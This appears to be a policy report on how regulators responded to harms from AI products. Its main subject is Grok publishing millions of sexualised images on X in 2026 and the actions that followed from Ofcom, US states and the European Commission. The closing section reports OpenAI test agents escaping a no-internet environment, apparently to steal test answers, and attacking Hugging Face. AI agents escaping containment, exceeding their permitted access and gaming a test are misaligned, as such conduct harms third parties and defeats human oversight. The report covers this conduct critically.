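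Each attorney general also acts for only one state. Florida can seek an order for minors in Florida, but a 15-year-old in Georgia would benefit only if OpenAI changed ChatGPT everywhere. The company may do that, because maintaining separate versions for 50 states would be inconvenient. Dividing power among the states also has an advantage over the Irish system, because one slow or reluctant office can't hold up the rest.

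States also cannot make a contested case go quickly. Texas sued Google in October 2022 for collecting face and voice data without consent. As of March 2025 the case had no trial date, according to ACC's *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025). Google settled the suit and two other Texas privacy cases for $1.375 billion in May 2025.

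## Grok's sexualised images in the first weeks of 2026

At the turn of 2026, Grok published millions of sexualised images on X, many of them altered photographs of real women. Authorities in Asia, Europe and the United States had to respond to the same feature and facts within weeks, so their responses are easier to compare than those to ChatGPT or My AI. X made its main changes to Grok by 14 January, before any British, American or EU authority had ordered it to. By early December 2026, no British or American authority had announced a final decision.

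### What the feature did

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a tool for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Users could put someone in a bikini or remove their clothes with a short written request. Grok's account on X posted the altered pictures publicly.

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The subjects included influencers, actresses and everyday users of X.

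Other software could already fake such pictures, but Grok published them on a large social network. *Grok'd*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience, found similar or repeated wording in more than half of the image requests the group collected. The group argued that moderating key phrases could have quickly curbed the images. If so, X could have acted in the first days without retraining a model.

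### How many images

Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised and estimated from this that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in that period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

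The two estimates are closer than they appear because the CCDH also counted men and children. Newswav, which republished The Independent's article, put the CCDH's figure for women at almost two million. The agreement is useful because critics could suspect the CCDH of bias, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech.

Sampling error hardly matters for the estimate of three million, since a sample of 20,000 fixes the 65% to within about 0.7 percentage points. The definition matters much more, because the CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. It did not examine the original photos, the requests or whether anyone had consented, so some of the images may show adults who were happy with the result. However, both estimates leave out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

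The CCDH's figure for children, 23,338, is much less certain because it comes from multiplying 101 images in the sample by about 231. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially one altered by software. Wrongly counting 20 young-looking adults as children would inflate the estimate by about 4,600, and missing 20 teenagers would lower it by as much.

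The figure also doesn't show how many children were harmed, since one child may appear in many images, or how many images were illegal, since the law doesn't always cover swimwear. Other researchers can't easily check the sample because in the UK, for example, possessing an intimate image of a child is a crime even if it is computer-generated. But even half the CCDH's estimate would mean more than 1,000 images a day.

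Attorneys general relied on outside counts of the images. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cited an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. California cited an analysis of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. Most of that period came before Musk's post, so the problem had started before the surge.

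### How X responded

At the start of January, X put the responsibility on users, warning through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

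| Date | X | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Adds the photo-editing tool | |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, asks X for an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 January | Limits Grok's image creation on X to paying users | |
| 10 and 11 January | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | Restricts image editing for all users | California opens an investigation |
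| 16 January | | California sends a cease-and-desist letter |
| 23 January | | 35 attorneys general write to xAI |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens proceedings |
| 3 February | | The ICO opens an investigation; Paris prosecutors search X's offices |

The first restriction cut the number of images significantly. When X introduced the second, it said Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then ignored most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

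Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app still undressed real people in images. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok, and *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reported that the public account was posting far fewer sexualised images, but that the chatbot still made them after the reporters warned it that the subjects had not consented or would be humiliated.

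### Blocks in Asia and a search in Paris

Asian authorities were the fastest to block Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia did so within two weeks of the feature's launch, and both restored access by early February after X promised safeguards. The blocks resembled the Italian Garante's block of ChatGPT, but neither country published a detailed list of conditions as the Garante had.

Paris prosecutors added the images to a criminal investigation of X that had begun in 2025, and searched the company's Paris offices on 3 February. A search can produce documents that a company would not volunteer, but prosecutors have to prove a crime, which takes longer than showing that a platform neglected a duty.

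### Ofcom and the limits of British law

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's nearest equivalent to the DSA. X answered Ofcom's questions by the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on the next working day (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed the risks to British users before making significant changes to its service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, and ministers said they would support this if necessary, according to TechRound.

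On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that it had sent X legally binding requests for information the week after opening the case. It also explained why it could investigate images on X but not the creation of illegal images in xAI's standalone Grok app. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. When a chatbot makes an image for one person in private, the Act usually does not apply unless the image is pornographic, and then the main duty is to check users' ages.

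The ICO has wider scope to act here, because data protection law also covers how a company uses people's photos in private. Its investigation covers X and xAI, and both the development and use of Grok. The ICO had announced no further steps by early December.

According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The ICO had not reported doing this with My AI. Ofcom did not give the audit's results in its October update.

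Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, discussed Grok's "nudification" with MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) and admitted that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know". A lack of staff is probably not the main reason for this, since Ofcom had added about 450 people for online safety, more than the entire staff of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Platforms have to write a risk assessment, but they have to send it to Ofcom only if Ofcom formally asks. Ofcom has refused to say, in response to a freedom of information request, whether X submitted one.

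### California's letter

California opened its investigation on 14 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. Two days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists four legal grounds.

| California law | What it covers |
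|---|---|
| Civil Code, section 1708.86 | Sexually explicit deepfakes made or shared without consent |
| Penal Code, section 311 and following | Child sexual abuse material |
| Penal Code, section 647(j)(4) | Distributing intimate images without consent |
| Business and Professions Code, section 17200 | Unfair competition, including business practices that break other laws |

Bonta demanded that xAI stop making or publishing sexually explicit images of minors and of adults who had not consented, and stop helping others do so. The demand about helping others counters X's argument that its users are to blame. Bonta also demanded an end to images showing sexual conduct by anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18, so xAI could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew a child's real age.

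The demands cover far fewer images than the three million the CCDH counted. Many of those showed people in swimwear or underwear, which may be humiliating without being "sexually explicit" in the legal sense. A state that wants to stop those images needs a different argument, such as Virginia's later one about misleading consumers.

xAI had five days to confirm what it was doing, which gave it until 21 January. California announced nothing when the deadline passed, and the next day Conger and colleagues reported that people could still make sexual content in Grok's app and on its website. In late November Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, noted that the state had given no update since January. xAI may have answered privately. If it did not, it faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

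### From a joint letter to lawsuits

Arizona also opened an investigation in January. A spokesman for its attorney general linked the decision to press reports, including a Wired article, according to The Center Square's *California, Arizona launch investigations into Grok*.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) summarises the letter. The attorneys general accepted that the new limits seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted assurances that the limits worked and would last. They also asked xAI to delete existing images, act against the users who had made them, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit their content. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*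 does not list California, Texas or Florida among the signatories. According to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026), the signatories acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but argued that Grok "merits special attention".

Two of the signatories, Virginia and Oregon, sued on 23 November, ten months later. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation of its Consumer Protection Act. The state alleges that X and xAI falsely told consumers they were being protected from abuse.

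Texas used a similar argument against Pieces, but Texas had an exact error rate to challenge, while Virginia has to show what X and xAI promised about safeguards. Virginia also relies on xAI's marketing of "spicy mode", a Grok setting for explicit content. The marketing helps Virginia argue that xAI weakened the safeguards deliberately, but xAI can reply that customers knew what they were getting. The argument is weaker for the women in the photos, many of whom never chose to use Grok.

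The company answered that such material was "abhorrent" and that the people who try to create it should be prosecuted. It had also blamed users in January.

### Where the cases stand

In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, including its systems for reports and complaints. It stopped examining X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, without making a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the investigation as open and promises another update before the end of the year. Ofcom would still have to issue a provisional notice and hear X's answer before a final decision. In a separate dispute, X, Meta and TikTok failed to overturn Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*).

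| | Harm made public | First formal step | First binding step | Final decision | Outcome after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Around 1 January 2026 | By 10 and 11 January | 10 and 11 January, blocks | Access restored by early February | No appeal known |
| UK, Ofcom | Around 1 January 2026 | 12 January | The following week, information requests | None public | |
| UK, ICO | Around 1 January 2026 | 3 February | None public | None public | |
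| Paris prosecutors | Around 1 January 2026 | Early January, added to an existing case | 3 February, search | None public | |
| California | Around 1 January 2026 | 14 January | None public | None public | |
| Arizona | Around 1 January 2026 | January | None public | None public | |
| Virginia and Oregon | Around 1 January 2026 | Investigations, dates not public | None public | None; lawsuits filed 23 November | |

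In June, months after X's promises, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit fakes still available on Grok's own platform.

### What moved X

X introduced both restrictions before California's letter, the joint letter and the Commission's proceedings, so none of those actions can have caused the restrictions. California opened its investigation on the day of the second restriction, which left little time for one to have caused the other.

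The first restriction, on 8 January, came after a week of bad publicity and one day before Ofcom's deadline. Either could have prompted it. By 14 January X faced more threats. Two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a case that could end in a blocking order, and British ministers had backed that option. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have hurt X in every country at once. Neither company removed the apps, but either may have warned X privately, which would not appear in a public timeline.

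The scope of the restrictions is better evidence of X's motives than their dates. X restricted Grok's public account, where journalists and researchers could count the images, and left the app and website largely unrestricted. A company worried about publicity would do that, but so would one worried about Ofcom, which has little power over images made in private. X also said it would block such requests in countries where the images are illegal, which suggests that the law played some part.

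The episode is good for comparing how fast regulators acted, but poor for measuring what each of them achieved. X changed a product used worldwide, so users in countries with passive regulators got most of the same protection as users in Britain. That left no unaffected group of countries for comparison, which a proper natural experiment would need.

Ofcom can claim a clearer effect on a less publicised problem. During its investigation it found that some accounts could open age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom reported it. Newspapers had not been campaigning about this fault, so pressure from the regulator is the most likely reason X acted. But Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and it was probably much cheaper to fix than a feature that had brought X record traffic.

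## The European Commission's case against X over Grok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026, twelve days after X had restricted image editing for all users. The Commission had been asking the company about generative AI since 2024. By early December 2026 it had issued no preliminary findings and imposed no interim measures, so X had not yet had to answer a formal accusation. The Commission's quickest DSA cases reached preliminary findings within the same amount of time, although others took two or three times as long.

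### Two years of questions

On 14 March 2024, three months before the European Parliament elections, the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to eight services: Google Search, Microsoft's Bing, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were handling chatbots that invent facts, the rapid spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters, as well as risks related to illegal content, gender-based violence, children and mental health. The questions covered both the features that create such material and the platforms that spread it. X received these questions 21 months before it added Grok's photo-editing tool.

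Microsoft's answer was incomplete, so on 17 May the Commission sent it a second request, this time by formal decision. The Commission demanded internal documents and data about Bing's Copilot chatbot and image generator by 27 May.

Nothing public came of this. The European Commission's log of its DSA actions, updated on 6 November 2026, lists no proceedings against Bing. Microsoft may have sent satisfactory documents, or the Commission may have lost interest after the elections. The Commission can evidently escalate within about two months when a company withholds information, but outsiders cannot tell what it learned from the documents or whether Microsoft changed either feature.

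The Commission's next known request for information about a generative feature went to X on 19 September 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic content. X added the photo-editing tool 101 days later. The Commission was right to be concerned about Grok, but such a request does not oblige a company to stop launching features while it answers.

### What the Commission suspects

On 8 January 2026, while the images were still spreading, the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. The order lasts until the end of 2026, according to Particle.news' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X Over Grok’s Sexualized AI Images*. Since the case is still open, the Commission will probably have to extend the order.

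The proceedings followed on 26 January. The full announcement, which IT-Online reproduced, describes three suspected failures:

- X did not properly assess the risks of Grok's functions on its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being (Article 34).
- X did not take adequate measures against those risks (Article 35).
- X did not write a special risk report on Grok's functions, and send it to the Commission, before deploying them (Articles 34 and 42).

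The third duty, to assess a new function before launch, is the most important for a generative feature. Platforms assess their risks once a year, but X launched the editing tool on 29 December and most of the damage came within the next two weeks. An annual report would have described the harm months later. Only the third duty applied while X could still have prevented it.

A missing report may also be the easiest failure to prove, because the Commission would know whether it had received one. To show that X's safeguards were inadequate, by contrast, the Commission has to argue about what a reasonable platform would have built, and X can answer with technical evidence that officials may struggle to judge.

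The duty covers only functions "likely to have a critical impact" on a platform's risks. X has offered Grok in various forms since 2024, so it could still argue that the editing tool was a small addition to an existing image generator. That argument seems weak for a tool that let anyone undress a stranger in a photo and then posted the result in public, especially as the Commission had asked X about deepfakes in 2024. But to answer it, the Commission would have to say when an update becomes a new function, which would be useful to AI companies that change their products every few weeks.

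A report written before launch would not necessarily have stopped X, because the company would have written it. The duty is useful mainly because it gives a regulator written predictions to compare with what happened. By 2026, the Commission had begun to make such comparisons in other cases. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many of them use Facebook and Instagram. The fine against Temu also concerned a poor assessment.

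### The link to the 2023 investigation

On the same day, the Commission extended its older case against X, open since 18 December 2023, to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. X had just announced a move to a recommender built on Grok and had published the code on 20 January, six days earlier. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the new system replaces hand-written ranking rules with the model's predictions.

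The two investigations concern different uses of AI. The chatbot makes images, and the recommender decides how many people see them. Examining them together makes sense because a sexualised picture does much less harm if ten people see it than if a million do. The Commission also had useful material from the older case. In January 2025 it had ordered X to keep documents about its recommender, demanded information by formal decision, and asked for access to the interfaces through which outside software reads X's data.

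The drawback is that the older case has been slow. By December 2026, its parts on illegal content and recommender systems had been open for almost three years without a decision. A narrow case about one missing report might have finished sooner.

When the Commission opens proceedings, national regulators also lose their DSA powers over the same suspected breaches. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, takes part because X has its EU base in Dublin, but it can't bring a separate DSA case over Grok. Under American law, by contrast, Virginia and Oregon could sue while California said nothing. If the Commission hesitates, Europeans have to rely on other laws, such as the privacy law that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is using.

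### Why there was no emergency order

The Commission said in January that it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (Rankin, 2026) reported that an official was not convinced by the changes X had already made. No order followed, and the Commission has not publicly explained why in detail.

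Timing is the most likely reason the Commission did not order interim measures. Such measures are for emergencies, and X's restrictions had already cut the number of public images sharply. Much of what remained came from Grok's separate app and website, which the case does not clearly cover. An order in the first week of January would have been easier to justify, but the Commission had not yet opened proceedings. By the time it was ready, X could have argued in court that the emergency was over.

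The Commission also had little experience of imposing interim measures under the DSA. Its log lists none in any DSA case, and only one announcement that it intended to impose them, against TikTok in 2024. It can act quickly under other laws. In its June 2026 competition order on WhatsApp, it gave Meta five working days to comply. In that case, officials could point to rival AI assistants that were then losing access, whereas X had already partly withdrawn its feature.

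| | Harm made public | First formal step | First binding step | Final decision | Outcome after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's AI features | No single event | 14 March 2024, request for information | 17 May 2024, request by decision | None public | |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Mid-2025 | 19 September 2025, request for information | 8 January 2026, order to keep documents | None public | |
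| Grok's sexualised images | Around 1 January 2026 | 8 January 2026, the same order | 8 January 2026 | None public | |

The Commission took its first binding step on the images about a week after they became news, as fast as Indonesia or Malaysia acted, but that order only required evidence to be preserved. No binding act under the DSA has yet required X to change Grok.

### Three risk reports without Grok

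The best public evidence against X is its own three annual risk reports, in which the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok. X's first assessment was due in August 2023 and xAI didn't release Grok until that November, which could excuse the omission from the first report. X has no such excuse for the later reports, because by then Grok was generating text and images inside X.

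Vergnolle also examined how X assessed the risk that mattered most, the spread of child sexual abuse material. In one report, X called such material a "highly adversarial area", meaning that offenders keep looking for ways around the rules, but concluded that it had the problem under control and rated the spread a "low risk item". Its reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and keeping children off the platform. This does not protect a child who has never used X but whose photo a stranger uploads to Grok.

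Her article cites press reports that the team responsible for preventing serious harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or about 28 million per person on a team of three. Other staff may have worked on safety as well, and the user figure is an outside estimate, but even a tenth as many users per person would be alarming.

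Her findings do not settle the case, because X may have sent the Commission a separate report on Grok before the launch, and such a report would not have to be public. The Commission would know whether it had received one, so its suspicion that X failed to send one suggests that no such report exists, but it has not yet made a finding.

### Is Grok part of X?

The case also depends on whether a chatbot counts as part of the platform when another company in the same group builds it. Article 34 covers risks from a platform's service "and its related systems", including algorithmic systems. It lists recommender, moderation and advertising systems among the factors to consider, but not chatbots.

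Regulators have described the companies' roles differently. In its announcement, the Commission says that "the provider of X" developed Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) describes Grok as a group of models developed by xAI. The ICO (2026) avoided choosing between the companies by opening investigations into both X's Irish company and X.AI.

Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok whether it is part of X's own service or a related system. Grok comes in three variants, and after studying the legal and technical links between X and xAI, she concluded that it is one or the other. She wants the Commission to clearly define "related system" so that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their assessments when it suits them.

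X does not seem to have published a legal argument on the point. In public it has blamed users who request illegal images, pointed to its new restrictions and said that it does not tolerate child sexual exploitation. Its best argument on scope would probably be that xAI is a separate company with its own model, and that X is responsible only for what people post. That is hard to maintain for Grok's account on X, which replied to users' posts and published the pictures itself, though it would be plausible if users made pictures elsewhere and uploaded them. X's two restrictions in January also showed that it could control the feature.

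The argument is stronger for versions of Grok outside X. The Commission's announcement concerns "Grok's functionalities in the X service", so the standalone app and website are probably outside the case, as they are largely outside Ofcom's. The Commission could enforce the DSA's heaviest duties against the app only if the app itself qualified as a very large service. The threshold is 45 million users in the EU, which is more than half of the app's 83.5 million users worldwide.

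On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It is the first chatbot the Commission has designated in its own right, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to GRC Report. OpenAI will then have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks and cannot argue that ChatGPT is part of another platform. The Commission had not published the decision by early November, so it is unclear whether the duties cover everything ChatGPT does or mainly its web search.

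### How slow is the case?

The Commission promised in January to investigate "as a matter of priority". Its cases have moved at very different speeds after the opening of proceedings. The day counts in the table come from the dates in the Commission's log and press releases.

| Case | Opened | Days to preliminary findings | Days to final decision | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
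| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | None issued | 105 | Binding commitments |
| X, checkmarks, advertising archive, data access | 18 December 2023 | 207 | 718 | €120 million fine |
| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 270 | 574 | €200 million fine |
| TikTok, advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | 451 | 655 | Binding commitments |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 461 | 858 | €550 million fine |
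| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | 947 | | Open |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | 19 February 2024 | 991 | | Open |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | None after 313 | | Open |

At 313 days, the Grok case is behind the pace of the first X case and the Temu case, but still well short of the time the others took. That would be respectable for an ordinary investigation, but it is disappointing for one that the Commission called a priority and that concerns content nobody disputes is illegal when it depicts children.

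The first X case shows how long the steps after a fine can take. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that X had 60 working days after the December 2025 fine to say what it would do about its paid checkmarks. The Commission approved X's action plan in July 2026, almost 31 months after opening the case. *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that the Commission called the plan an important step in the right direction. If the Grok case takes as long, X will have an approved plan in August 2028.

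The Meta case is closer in substance because it concerns AI-generated fakes and bad risk assessments. The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly analysed the tactics of scammers, who use AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to sell fake investments (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. Those reports gave the Commission a pattern to criticise, but users saw scams throughout the four years.

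The fastest case, over TikTok Lite, is also the closest precedent. TikTok launched the app, which rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain in April 2024. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. X may have broken the same duty to assess risks in advance. The Commission requested information on 17 April, and on 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. On 5 August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently.

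TikTok had little to lose, since the programme was new and ran in only two countries. Grok is central to X's business, and X's owner is far more willing to fight the Commission. These different stakes explain much of the difference in speed, but so does the Commission's threat of interim measures against TikTok, which came with a deadline while the feature was still running. X made its changes before the Commission opened a case, and kept enough of the feature to make a settlement harder.

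A commitment might still be the quickest way to end the Grok case. X could promise to assess every new Grok function before launch and to let outsiders test its image filters, and breaching either promise would expose it to a fine. But the Commission would give up a ruling on the scope question, so other companies would not learn whether they must assess a sister company's chatbot.

### Pressure from Washington

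According to PPC Land, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, called the Commission's first fine against X "excessive", and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, described it as an attack on all American technology platforms. X closed the Commission's advertising account two days after the fine. Later that month the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

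The US Justice Department backed X's court challenge in September 2026, arguing that the Commission was trying to reach companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", as Cook and Chan reported. That argument is weak in X's case, because X has an Irish company and reports 115.1 million monthly users in the EU. The department also warned that the fine could have significant implications for other American online platforms.

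A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to write laws protecting its citizens and that the Commission had a solid case. He did not expect the court fight to affect trade talks with Washington. Earlier that month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of DSA enforcement, had answered a broader American attack on AI rules by saying that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). The lawsuits by state attorneys general support her claim.

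The record also contradicts the claim that the DSA singles out American companies. The Commission has designated Chinese platforms as well (EU Law Analysis, 2025), and two Chinese-owned marketplaces received €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines so far. A sceptic could argue that the Commission finds it easier to fine companies whose government has less power to retaliate.

It is hard to say whether the pressure has slowed the Grok case. Jóźwiak blamed the slow pace of DSA enforcement before the first fine partly on legal complexity and partly on transatlantic tension during trade talks and the war in Ukraine. The Commission has since issued preliminary findings against Meta in April, July and December 2026, so it has not stopped acting against American companies. It may still be taking more care with Musk's company, which has the US government on its side in court. Outsiders cannot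 easily tell political caution from careful preparation for an appeal that is sure to come, and both may be slowing the case.

### The ban on nudification tools

EU legislators adopted a ban on AI "nudification" tools before the Commission reached preliminary findings in its Grok case, which it had opened under an earlier law. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 December 2026, 310 days after the case opened. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the work on the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

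*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the two points that the ban adds to the Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that make or edit lifelike media, including sound, depicting a recognisable person's intimate parts or the person taking part in a sexual act, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell or provide such systems in the EU, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

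The ban also covers general-purpose products. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers must build in adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. An image generator with weak filters can therefore break the law even if its maker advertises it for harmless uses.

Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. In her view, Grok lacked guardrails because its makers removed them or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. Her case is strong for Grok on X, because the DSA already required X to assess the feature and reduce its risks, and a new prohibition does not speed up the old investigation.

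Her argument is weaker outside X. The AI Act applies to the provider of the AI system, so regulators can pursue xAI over the standalone app without proving that the app is a "related system" of a large platform. They can also use the Act against small websites that exist only to digitally undress people. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reports an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. It found that the ten leading sites together drew just over six million visits from the EU in October, so none of them comes near the threshold for the DSA's heaviest duties.

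The ban may also miss many of the Grok images. A picture of a woman in a transparent bikini might count as showing her intimate parts, but one of her in an ordinary swimsuit probably would not. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

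Nine of the ten sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. One afternoon is too short to test any law, but the sites' operators had known the date for months. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the Parliament and a past target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Enforcement depends partly on new national offices, and Ireland's, which should matter most for large technology companies, was five months old.

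The Commission first went back to the DSA, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how nudification apps reach people through their services. It asked how the companies assess the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, according to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026). Those companies can cut off apps that a regulator would struggle to reach in another country, although removing an app from a store does not close its website.

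## California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the break-in. Unlike the earlier cases, this one concerns experiments on unreleased models, so the state depends heavily on what OpenAI hands over. California says its subpoenas have produced little beyond public material and redacted messages. It is suing under general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices, and no court has yet decided whether they cover a developer's internal tests.

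### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

OpenAI's agents escaped testing and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to their test. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's summary of the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and took roughly 17,600 hostile actions.

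OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own only after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and within two days Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) described renewed urgency over whether anyone could prevent a similar incident on a larger scale.

Neither OpenAI nor any regulator discovered the break-in. A victim with weaker security might have missed it or blamed ordinary criminals. California says that OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks, including some on code databases and foreign government health databases. In another incident, the agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

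### From disclosure to lawsuit

The first official response came on 3 August, 13 days after the disclosure, when 15 Republican attorneys general sent Sam Altman a letter whose first signatory was the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They asked OpenAI to keep 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. They set no deadline for a reply and asked no direct questions, but warned that a court could punish OpenAI for destroying evidence.

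The attorneys general relied on public sources, such as Reuters, the BBC and Hugging Face's own technical report. Some also described the incident imprecisely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the model, when the problem was that an unreleased model got out. The difference matters legally because consumer law was written mainly for things that companies sell.

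The attorneys general demanded a halt to the tests, which developers run to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. A long halt could mean releasing models whose hacking ability nobody had measured. The attorneys general allowed for this by making the halt conditional, but did not say what proof of safety would satisfy them.

On 24 August Alabama, which had signed the letter, announced a subpoena. The state attorney general's office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it was looking for breaches of Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. Alabama was the first state known to have ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the break-in, 34 days after the disclosure.

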